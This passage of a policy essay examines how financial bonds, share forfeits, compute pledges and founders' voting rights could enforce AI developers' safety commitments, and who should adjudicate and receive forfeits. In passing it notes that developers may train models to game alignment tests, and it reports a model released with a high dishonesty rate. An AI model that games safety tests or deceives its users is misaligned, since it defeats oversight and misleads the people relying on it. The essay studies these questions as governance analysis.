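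Fining Anthropic in shares would not make its managers fear a takeover, which is one supposed benefit of such fines. A large block of shares in an outsider's hands can make a company easier to take over. But a buyer could not take control of Anthropic by acquiring a block of ordinary shares, because its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board.

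### What if the shares rise because the developer broke its promise?

A share forfeit might not deter a developer from releasing a model early, because investors may welcome the release, and the rise in the share price could outweigh the loss from issuing new shares.

Suppose a developer will be worth $1 trillion if it keeps a promise and $1.01 trillion if it breaks it, but is certain to forfeit 2% of its shares for breaking it. If it breaks the promise, the original shareholders own 98% of $1.01 trillion, or about $990 billion, which is $10 billion less than if it had kept it. But if breaking the promise adds $50 billion instead of $10 billion, their 98% is worth $1.029 trillion, and they come out $29 billion ahead.

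In general, if V is the company's value when it keeps the promise, G is the gain from breaking it, s is the share of the company forfeited and p is the enforcement probability, the forfeit deters when

ps ≥ G / (V + G)

This leaves out any harm to the developer's reputation. For a company worth $1 trillion, the formula gives these shares:

| Gain from breaking the promise | Share needed if enforcement is certain | Share needed if enforcement has an even chance |
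|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| $50 billion | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| $200 billion | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Share forfeits do have this flaw, but so do cash forfeits. If enforcement is certain, a cash forfeit of $20 billion outweighs any gain up to $20 billion, and a 2% share forfeit outweighs any gain up to about $20.4 billion. Shares do slightly better because the recipient also gets 2% of the gain. Either forfeit fails when the gain is much larger, such as when a rival would take the developer's lead during a delay. Shareholders might then have to risk a third of the company, which few would agree to do.

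Pledged shares deter a developer least when it is failing. A company close to bankruptcy may be the most tempted to release a model early, and by then 2% of it may be worth very little, as the coal companies' self-bonds lost their value when they were needed. A developer could cover this case by also putting cash in escrow. Holding $5 billion there would cost $300 million a year at the rates used above, and the $5 billion would still be there if the shares collapsed.

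### Founders' holdings

A company's forfeit falls on all its shareholders, most of whom have no part in the decision to break a promise. The people who do decide could post their own wealth instead, and the sum could be much smaller because it only has to outweigh their personal gain. Suppose a founder owns 1% of the trillion-dollar developer, and breaking the promise would add $10 billion to its value. The founder would gain $100 million. With an even chance of enforcement, a personal forfeit of $200 million would offset that gain, and this is a hundredth of what the company would have to post.

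This arithmetic covers only money. A founder may want to win the race for its own sake, or may believe the world is safer if their company stays ahead. A loss of $200 million might not change the mind of someone worth $10 billion. The company would also have to be barred from reimbursing the founder for the loss.

Founders may care more about control than money. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own the company that holds its special voting share. They could agree to give up that share, and with it their 50.1% of the votes, if Anthropic broke a stated promise. The share has no economic value, so if the agreement cancelled it, nobody would profit from finding a breach. The share would then come close to Williamson's ideal hostage, which the giver values and the holder does not want. No one is known to have proposed this, and it would help only if the directors and shareholders who gained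 power were more careful than the founders.

### Computing capacity

A developer could also stake its right to use some of its computers, though no known proposal does this for safety frameworks. A developer that breaks a promise to pause does so to train or release a model sooner. Unlike losing money, losing the computers it needs for the next model would reduce what it gains from the breach. The penalty would also still deter companies if AI made them so rich that $20 billion looked small.

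A developer could pledge its access to computing and keep using the computers unless it broke its commitment. About a year of computing for research and development would have cost $20 billion at the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026. But the developer rents much of its capacity, and the companies that own the computers would have to agree to cut it off. They might refuse because they would lose a large customer or have to find another one. If the developer went bankrupt, it could usually choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep, and it would fight to keep the one for computing.

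A developer that forfeited computing capacity might also replace it by renting elsewhere. Anthropic rented about $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. The forfeit would therefore work best when computers were scarce and the developer could not quickly replace what it had lost.

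## What should trigger forfeiture, and who should decide?

Someone must establish that a developer broke its promise before it forfeits the cash, shares or computing capacity it has posted. The contract must name a trigger (the event that causes forfeiture) and an adjudicator (who decides whether it has occurred). These choices largely determine both the enforcement probability, p, and the risk that an honest developer wrongly loses its stake.

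A bond would need a more precise promise than existing safety frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

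### Four possible triggers

A developer could forfeit its bond if its model causes harm, or if the developer does something it promised not to do, misses a required step, or weakens the policy itself. Under any of these triggers, a developer can lose a bond it should have kept or keep one it should have lost.

| Trigger | Example | How an honest developer could forfeit | How a dishonest one could escape |
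|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A model helps someone carry out a deadly attack | It took every precaution and was unlucky | It was lucky, or nobody can prove that its model was involved |
| Forbidden act | The developer releases a model that failed a safety test | The test flags a safe model | The test misses a dangerous model |
| Missed step | A promised risk report does not appear on time | The report is three days late for a harmless reason | It publishes an empty report on time |
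| Weakened policy | The developer removes a promise to pause | A sensible correction looks like a weakening | It hides the weakening in a definition or footnote |

A harm trigger requires the adjudicator to find that serious harm occurred and that the developer's model caused it. Causation can be hard to prove, since an attacker might use several companies' models or a stolen copy. The developer can also dispute the cause for years or pay victims to keep quiet. Catastrophe bonds usually have triggers of this general kind. With such a trigger, a developer that broke a promise to pause would owe nothing until someone got hurt.

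To rule on a forbidden act, the adjudicator needs to know what the developer did and whether the conditions for the ban applied. Outsiders can see a public release but not how a company uses a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. A developer can also train a model to do well on safety tests without making it safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment tests.

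A missed step is usually easier to observe, but the developer can argue that the step wasn't due. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. A bond could avoid this argument by requiring an evaluation before every update that customers receive, however small the improvement.

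The adjudicator can detect a weakened policy by comparing the old text with the new one, as long as the company publishes both, but deciding which is weaker takes judgment. A developer can also leave the text unchanged and interpret it more loosely, or make its binding promises in a different document. Gallagher reports that the separate framework Anthropic published shortly before California's law took effect is much thinner than its voluntary policy.

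The simplest remedy is to attach a fixed copy of the promise to the bond. The developer could rewrite its public policy, but the attached copy would still bind it. To allow for improvements, the contract could let the developer replace the copy immediately if the adjudicator agreed, or after two years' notice otherwise. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. Under this rule, without the adjudicator's agreement, that change would have taken effect in February 2028.

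### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a framework with an unusually clear limit. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test counts how often a model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%.

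The company wrote in the card that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also thought the overall risk was low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. It suggested that the high score might partly reflect the model's safety training, which taught it to answer any question that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

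This argument has some merit, because a programmer can often check whether code works without relying on the model's honesty. But xAI acknowledges in the same card that people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do. The limit she describes had no exception for coding models, so xAI either broke its rule or added an exception after seeing the score. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company did not directly acknowledge a violation.

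xAI published the score itself, so no investigation was needed to discover the problem, but nobody had the authority to reject its excuse. OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

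### A tighter clause

A bond backing xAI's promise could use wording like this:

> The Developer will not give anyone outside the company access to a model whose dishonesty rate exceeds 50% on the version of the MASK test fixed in this contract. The limit applies to every model, whatever its purpose, expected users or other abilities. Before release, the Evaluator will test the exact version users will receive, with the same standing instructions and in every mode users can select. The highest rate from these tests counts. If the Developer releases a model without the Evaluator's result, it forfeits the bond as if the model had exceeded the limit. Only the Evaluator can grant an exception, in writing and before release.

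Under this clause, it would not matter that xAI had designed Grok Code Fast 1 for coding, expected few people to chat with it, or had a more capable model in Grok 4. The company could still argue that a coding model deserved an exception, but it would have to persuade an outsider before release.

Results for other models show why the clause needs so much detail. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. It would pass in one mode and fail in the other, so the clause counts the worse result. The contract must also specify the version of the test, because developers may switch to a new one. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". The Evaluator has to run the test because a developer that could lose billions of dollars by reporting a bad score might prefer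 not to run it.

The clause would still produce some mistakes. If the test had 1,000 questions and a model's true dishonesty rate were 49%, the model would score above 50% about a quarter of the time by chance. Raising the forfeiture threshold to 53% would cut that probability to less than 1%, and Grok Code Fast 1 would still fail by a wide margin.

A 50% limit is not sensible, however well it is drafted. The LessWrong post calls it "comically bad", and Gallagher notes that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. A developer could also train its models on the test's questions, unless the fixed version included some that only the Evaluator had seen.

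### How certain should the adjudicator be?

Other triggers leave more room for disagreement. The evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Suppose Anthropic had staked a bond on not crossing that threshold without extra safeguards. It might well have lost the bond if it had to prove that its models were below the threshold, but kept it if its accuser had to prove that they had probably crossed it.

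A stricter standard of proof lets more breaches go unpunished, but it can be worth the cost. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by breaking its promise and has no reputation to lose. The adjudicator can use either of two standards:

| Standard of proof | Breaches that lead to forfeiture | Honest developers that forfeit | Forfeit needed | Honest developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
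| Lenient | 90% | 10% | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | $16.9 billion | $170 million |

The two standards deter the breach equally well. The strict one requires a larger bond but cuts an honest developer's expected loss by more than 85%, so a developer with enough assets should prefer to post more money and insist on stronger evidence.

### Courts, arbitrators and regulators

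A court can order a developer to hand over documents and can seize its assets if it refuses to pay. Most hearings are public. But a lawsuit can last for years, the judge may know little about AI, and members of the public generally can't enforce a contract they didn't sign unless it gives them rights.

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties choose, so a panel could include people who understand how to test AI models. They can often rule faster than a court, and more than 170 countries have signed a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce arbitration awards. Arbitration is usually confidential, though, so the public might never learn why a developer had kept its bond unless the contract required the arbitrators to publish their reasons.

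A regulator can demand evidence even if the developer doesn't cooperate. State attorneys general already have a limited role of this kind at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a critical report on the company's restructuring, says the attorneys general secured commitments covering decisions such as how quickly to resume training a model after an incident. But a government can relax its demands when its priorities change, as the Interior Department has proposed to do for oil companies' bonds.

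### How credit markets decide what counts as a default

The market for credit default swaps has a faster method. A swap pays its buyer if a named borrower defaults, so large sums can depend on whether a borrower's actions count as a default. Since 2009, committees of banks and investment firms have ruled on this for the whole market. Originally, each regional committee had ten banks that dealt in swaps and five investors. A committee needed an 80% majority to settle a disputed default, and otherwise passed the question to outside reviewers.

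The committees can rule within days. On 1 March 2012 the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece had not yet triggered the swaps on its debt. Eight days later, after Greece used new legal powers to force reluctant bondholders to accept losses, the committee ruled unanimously that it had. The committees publish how each member voted, which matters because members may own the swaps they rule on.

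A similar panel could rule on AI promises, but the evidence of a broken safety promise may be confidential, whereas the credit committees rely on public information. The panel would also be hard to staff, because few people understand frontier AI without working for a developer, investing in one or competing with one. Its members would need to have no stake in the outcome, or at least have interests that conflict with each other's.

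Credit markets also show how a claimant can try to bring about the trigger. In 2018 an investment fund that owned credit default swaps on the American homebuilder Hovnanian offered the company cheap financing. In return, Hovnanian would skip an interest payment on bonds that its own subsidiary owned, so that the swaps would pay out. After a lawsuit and a settlement, Hovnanian made the payment before its grace period ran out, and the industry later narrowed its definition of default. Whoever stood to collect a developer's bond might also encourage a technical breach, so the contract should not allow forfeiture for any breach that the claimant helped cause.

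### What evaluators inside the companies can see and publish

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see far more than a court or panel normally would. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

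A month later OpenAI agreed to admit four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research has published detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has done so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

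| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months | A handful of models, and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the published report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
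| What the evaluator can disclose about these limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on it | How the limits affected its conclusions | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

The right to remove information can leave readers with a report's conclusions but little of the evidence. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but an adjudicator would often need the same information. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings said that information about risk can overlap with what companies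 regard as trade secrets.

Limits on publication need not prevent a fair ruling, because the adjudicator could see the unpublished findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A bond contract could similarly require evaluators to send their complete findings to an outside panel whose members had agreed to keep them confidential.

Apollo Research's terms for interviewing OpenAI employees suggest another useful rule. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A panel could go further and count an unexplained refusal as evidence against the company.

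Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough to judge their hosts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from researchers that the evaluators at OpenAI have much less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

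Amodei wants frontier AI legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could make them harder for a company to remove. A bond could have a similar effect if the developer forfeited it for ending the evaluators' access early. Someone other than the evaluators should probably decide whether the bond is forfeited. If METR only reported what it found and a separate panel decided whether Anthropic should lose $20 billion, METR would be under less pressure to soften its findings.

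Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. A developer has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, but employees who don't know which disclosures are allowed may tell evaluators nothing, which lowers p even if the company never meant to silence anyone. A bond contract could reduce this uncertainty by setting up a secure channel to the evaluators and protecting anyone who used it. The company could still dismiss someone for sharing the same information elsewhere.

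### The rule against contractual penalties

Even after a clear breach, a court might refuse to enforce the forfeit. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts enforce an agreed payment for breaking a contract unless they consider it a penalty. American courts generally ask whether the sum is reasonable given the loss that the parties expected or that occurred, and how hard the loss is to prove. If the sum is unreasonably large, the claimant can recover only its actual loss.

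The $20 billion forfeit for skipping a six-week delay could easily fail this test. It is twice the developer's $10 billion gain because only half of breaches lead to forfeiture. Neither figure measures what the recipient lost from the breach, and a charity that received the money might have lost nothing.

English law is more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a payment is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. It upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost no money. In a case decided at the same time, a businessman had sold most of an advertising company and promised not to compete with it. The court held that he could lose millions of dollars in deferred payments and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply for breaking this promise. A safety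 bond would therefore have a better chance of being enforced under English law, especially if the recipient had a clear interest in AI safety.

Under American law, the parties could try to base the forfeit on expected harm. If releasing a model early added one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, the expected loss would be $20 billion. A court might find these numbers too speculative. It might also object that the public would bear the loss, so a government would be a more convincing recipient than a private group.

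The contract could instead give the developer the right to release its model early for a price of $20 billion. Courts consider how a clause works, not just what the parties call it, but they are more willing to enforce payment for a genuine choice. However, the developer would no longer be breaking a promise by releasing early. It could tell customers and staff that it had paid for an option, which would reduce R, the reputational loss.

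A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by making the bond a legal requirement. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep a $100,000 bond from a railway company that had failed to finish its line on time, although the state had not proved any loss. The state had required the bond by law in return for permission to build. A law requiring AI developers to post bonds would have a similar legal basis, though the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines.

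### Paying first and arguing later

A developer can benefit from disputing a forfeiture even if it eventually loses. If it earns 10% a year on its money and delays a $20 billion payment for five years, the payment is equivalent to only $12.4 billion on the day of the breach. Meanwhile, it can sell the model it promised not to release.

With a letter of credit, the recipient gets the money before any dispute is resolved. The bank checks only the required documents, and under the rules that most letters of credit follow, it has up to five banking days to do so. If the documents are in order, the bank must pay even if the developer insists that it kept its promise, unless there is clear evidence of fraud. In a 1977 English case, a manufacturer stopped work on greenhouses for Libyan customers because they had not arranged payment as agreed. The customers still demanded payment under the manufacturer's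 10% guarantee, and the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay.

That case also shows the danger of letting the recipient collect just by sending the bank a demand, since it can then take money from a developer that has done nothing wrong. But the letter of credit saves no time if the recipient must first obtain a final court judgment. It would be better for the bank to require a quick ruling from an independent panel. Britain has used a similar system for construction disputes since 1998. An adjudicator normally decides within 28 days and the loser pays straight away, but either side can then ask a court or arbitrator to decide the case afresh.

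For an AI bond, the recipient would have to leave the money untouched until any appeal was over, so that a developer that won could get it back. The developer could still argue that the forfeit was a penalty, since a letter of credit changes who holds the money during the dispute but not who is finally entitled to it. If the bank may pay only when the recipient asks, the recipient can waive the forfeit by not asking. The contract could prevent this by having the panel send its ruling directly to the bank and making that ruling the only document the bank needs to pay.

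## Who should receive the money, and would they claim it?

Even a fair panel needs someone to bring it a case. The obvious candidate is the beneficiary, who receives the forfeited assets. But a beneficiary who stands to gain $20 billion may allege breaches that never happened, while one who gains nothing, or who depends on the developer, may let real breaches pass. The first problem also arises in insurance. *Third-Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (2022) describes how outsiders extract money from health, car, kidnap and liability policies because they know the money is there.

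### How much should a claimant gain?

Whoever brings the claim need not receive the whole forfeit. Suppose it costs $20 million to investigate a breach and argue the case, and that a claimant wins half of genuine cases but only 1% of false ones. A genuine claim is then worth bringing if the reward for winning is at least $40 million, while a false one is worth bringing only if the reward is more than $2 billion. If c is the cost of a claim, q the chance that a genuine one succeeds and e the chance that a false one does, the reward W should satisfy

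c/q ≤ W < c/e

A claimant who kept all $20 billion would receive far more than this range allows, and an official who kept nothing would receive too little. Ambiguous evidence narrows the range. If one false claim in five succeeded, the reward could be no more than $100 million. The ceiling is probably even lower, because some developers would pay to settle a false claim before it reached the panel.

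In *Anti-Insurance*, the law professors Cooter and Porat (2001) suggest that when a promise fails, the payment should go to someone other than the person relying on it. A used-car buyer with a warranty may abuse the gearbox, so the seller would instead pay a third party if it breaks. The third party buys this right in advance. An investment fund could buy the right to collect a developer's forfeit in the same way. If investors saw a 5% chance of a $20 billion payout, the right would be worth about $1 billion, and the public could receive that money before any breach. The price would also indicate how much investors trusted the promise. However, the fund would have a strong incentive to bring weak claims. Cooter and Porat also warn that such contracts suit stable circumstances, because a third party's rights make the terms harder to change.

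### Eight possible beneficiaries

The table assumes that the developer has posted a bond for a promise about its own conduct, such as a promise to pause.

| Beneficiary | Right to claim | Information | Motive to claim | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Clear if a law requires the bond | Whatever regulators pass on | Weak, since officials keep nothing | Lobbying and changes of government |
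| Regulator's own budget | Needs a law that lets it keep the money | Good if it can demand evidence | Strong, perhaps too strong | Lobbying and threats to its funding |
| Injured people | Can sue for harm, but need a contract or law to claim the bond | Poor | Strong, but only after someone is hurt | Offers of quick, cheap settlements |
| Customers | The developer could grant it in their contracts | Poor, except about released models | Weak for each customer | They rely on the developer's models |
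| Rival developers | Only by contract | Technically expert, but outsiders | Very strong | Claims against their own promises |
| Safety research fund | Only by contract | Good if it has expert staff | Strong | May need the developer's money or access |
| Charity the developer dislikes | Only by contract | Poor | Strong | Little from the developer |
| Nobody | None, so the panel must act by itself | Whatever the panel can find | None | Pressure falls on the panel instead |

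A contract should state that the beneficiary may sue. Cooter and Porat cite a Louisiana case from 1861 in which a group of hatters agreed to close their shops on Sundays and to pay an orphanage $100 for any violation. When one of them opened on a Sunday, the orphanage sued and lost. The court thought it "strained and unnatural" to read the agreement as a gift to the orphans. Courts today are more willing to let an outsider enforce a contract, but they still look for evidence that the parties intended it.

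Injured people have the strongest moral claim to compensation, but a developer can break a promise to pause without injuring anyone. Raub finds in his fuller model that a hostage has to compensate the other side only when things are fairly likely to go wrong even if the promiser behaves well. When that risk is small, the promiser only has to stand to lose the hostage by cheating. A bond for conduct can therefore go to someone other than the victims, as long as the victims can still sue for any harm.

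Paying nobody removes the motive for false claims and avoids Williamson's worry that the holder of a hostage will try to seize it. But it doesn't work for every asset. If a developer issued new shares as a penalty and then cancelled them, its shareholders would lose nothing. If an escrow agent cancelled $20 billion of Treasury bills, the US government would owe $20 billion less, so taxpayers would still benefit. The special voting share held by Anthropic's founders is a better candidate for cancellation.

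### Why both sides may prefer a cheap settlement

After a breach, the developer and the beneficiary can still bargain. Suppose a $20 billion bond is payable to the government. As before, a 50% chance of losing it exactly offsets the $10 billion the developer would gain by breaking its promise.

Now suppose that collecting the bond would also hurt the government, because the developer would cancel data centres and lay off staff. If the government counts this as a loss of $12 billion, winning is worth only $8 billion to it, and an even chance of winning is worth $4 billion. Both sides prefer any settlement between $4 billion and $10 billion to a ruling. If they settle at the midpoint, the developer pays $7 billion and keeps $3 billion of its gain, so a developer that foresees this will break its promise.

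If collecting the forfeit costs the government nothing, settlement does not weaken the deterrent, because the government would refuse anything below the $10 billion the developer already expected to lose. Settlement weakens the deterrent when the beneficiary values the forfeit at less than the developer loses by paying it. In this example, restoring the deterrent would take a bond of $26 billion if the two sides always settled midway between the least the government would accept and the most the developer would pay, or $32 billion if the government always accepted its minimum. Taking the forfeit in shares might allow a smaller bond. If that cut the harm to the government from $12 billion to $2 billion, a bond of $21 billion would deter a developer that expected to settle at the midpoint.

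### Coal bonds that regulators did not want to call

Wyoming let Alpha Natural Resources keep mining without a valid bond in return for a $61 million claim. According to GAO, federal officials said it could be hard to make a struggling company finish reclamation or post more money without putting it out of business.

West Virginia faced a harder choice in March 2020, after the coal company ERP Environmental Fund had run out of money, laid off its whole workforce and left more than 100 mining permits unattended. Patterson reported in *W.Va. Regulators Sue Coal Operator ERP, Here's Why It Matters* that the state had already issued 160 notices of violation and 118 orders for failing to fix problems. The state could have revoked the permits and collected about $115 million in bonds, but it called that step "drastic" and instead asked a court to put a receiver in charge of the mines. The surety,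 Indemnity National, agreed to provide $1 million for the first 90 days.

The state had two reasons to hesitate. When it revokes a permit, its reclamation fund receives the bond but must also take over the clean-up. The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *WV Department of Environmental Protection Division of Mining & Reclamation* (2021) estimates that bonds cover only about 10% of the clean-up cost. The state also feared that the claim would bankrupt Indemnity, which had issued two-thirds of the state's coal bonds. Indemnity's other bonds might then have been worthless.

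Appointing a receiver may well have been the best way to protect the land, but it also showed other coal companies that the state would hesitate to call a very large set of bonds. The West Virginia Judiciary's *Order Regarding Motion of Special Receiver to Enforce Receivership Order* (2025) shows that the receivership was still in force more than five years later, and that nobody could take enforcement action against ERP's estate without permission from the receiver or the court.

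An AI regulator that collected a bond because a developer broke its promise to pause would not become responsible for a clean-up. But it could face the second problem if one surety, or a small group, had guaranteed several developers' promises. A $20 billion claim on one developer's bond might then leave the other promises without a guarantee. Holding each bond as cash in escrow avoids this.

### Letting other people bring the claim

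Under the US False Claims Act, a private person, often an employee, can sue a company for defrauding the government and typically keeps 15% to 30% of what is recovered, so enforcement does not depend on the government noticing every case. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counts a record 1,297 such suits that year. Whistleblowers' suits, including some from earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

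The government can take over a whistleblower's case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone. Suits that it declined to take over accounted for $2.29 billion in 2025, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers. This suggests that a second claimant can succeed where the first chose not to act. But some of the money may never be paid. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes large judgments under appeal, such as one of $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Whistleblowers' awards came to only $330 million, or just over 6% of the recoveries in their suits, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). Uncollected judgments may partly explain why that share is so low.

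A 15% reward would be too generous for a safety bond. It would pay $3 billion on a $20 billion forfeit, more than the $2 billion at which false claims become worthwhile in the earlier example. A $40 million reward would still be large for almost any employee. If the forfeit cut the share price by 2%, someone with $50 million in company shares would lose about $1 million, far less than the reward.

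Companies have argued that whistleblower suits are unconstitutional, partly because only properly appointed officers may sue for the government. A federal appeals court rejected that argument on 1 September 2026, but Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that other challenges are pending. A bond contract that gave private claimants rights of their own would avoid the question, since the claimants would not be suing on the government's behalf.

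A claimant may not need a reward. In 1992 environmental groups found that the waste company Laidlaw's incinerator in South Carolina was discharging illegal amounts of mercury into a river. They gave notice that they would sue. The law blocks a citizens' suit if the state is already prosecuting diligently, so Laidlaw invited the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyers drafted both the state's complaint and the settlement, according to SCELP's *Water and Wetlands*, an account by the groups' lawyers. The company also paid the filing fee, CP&DR reports. It settled for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply.

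According to the law firm Honigman, a federal court held that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the groups go ahead with their suit. They won a penalty of $405,800, four times the state's settlement. Under the Clean Water Act, that money goes to the US Treasury, and the groups could recover only their legal costs. Separating the right to claim from the right to the money worked in this case because the groups cared about the river.

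### Paying a cause the developer dislikes

On the website stickK, people can commit to a goal by promising money to a friend, a charity they support or a cause they dislike if they fail. *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* (Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEpps, 2023) analysed 17,654 stickK contracts. Users who named a disliked cause reported success six percentage points more often than those who named a friend or a charity they supported. *Punishment May Work for Dieters* (Palo Alto Medical Foundation Research Institute, 2016) describes a similar pattern in 3,857 weight-loss contracts. In both cases the users chose their own contracts, so the most determined people may simply have chosen the harshest ones.

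Few people choose to forfeit their own money to an organisation they oppose. In an experiment by Brimhall and colleagues, people stood to lose part of $2.50 for mistakes in a tedious task. Only 4% of those deciding where their own lost money would go chose an organisation they opposed, compared with 33% of those deciding for someone else. Developers might be just as reluctant, in which case a government would have to impose the choice.

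A hated cause is harder to choose for a company than for a dieter, because shareholders do not all dislike the same things. The closest equivalent is a rival, since the developer would lose the money and then have to compete against the company that received it. Forfeiting $20 billion to a rival might therefore deter the developer as well as paying a larger sum to the treasury. But the rival could spend the money on developing AI faster, and it might prefer that the developer break its promise. Similarly, if a developer that supports AI regulation forfeited $20 billion to a group that campaigns against regulation, the public could lose both the promised pause and future safety laws.

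### Conflicts of interest in AI

A safety research fund, though it seems a natural beneficiary, might be reluctant to claim a bond because much of the money in the field comes from people with a stake in the developers. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations to charity. If a fund hoping for gifts from those employees claimed Anthropic's bond, it would be taking money from its own potential donors. The fund might also need Anthropic's permission to study unreleased models.

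A foundation that owns part of the developer and appoints its directors would have a conflict of interest, because the bond could reward it for allowing a breach it is best placed to prevent. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and it appoints the company's directors. Suppose a foundation in that position were the beneficiary of a $20 billion bond, and the company could gain $10 billion by breaking its promise. After forfeiting the bond, the company would be worth $10 billion less. The foundation would lose $2.6 billion on its shares but receive $20 billion, leaving it $17.4 billion better off, while the other shareholders would lose $7.4 billion.

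Governments are customers as well as regulators. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that relied on a model might not want the model's developer to lose $20 billion, or might be glad that the developer had released a better model early. It could also offer to drop the claim in return for better terms on a military contract, in which case the public would get nothing for the broken promise.

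### Making it harder to let the developer off

Automatic payment is the simplest safeguard when the breach is obvious. If a promised report has not appeared by the deadline, the escrow agent can release the money without anyone making a claim. If the breach is disputed, someone still has to bring the evidence to the panel.

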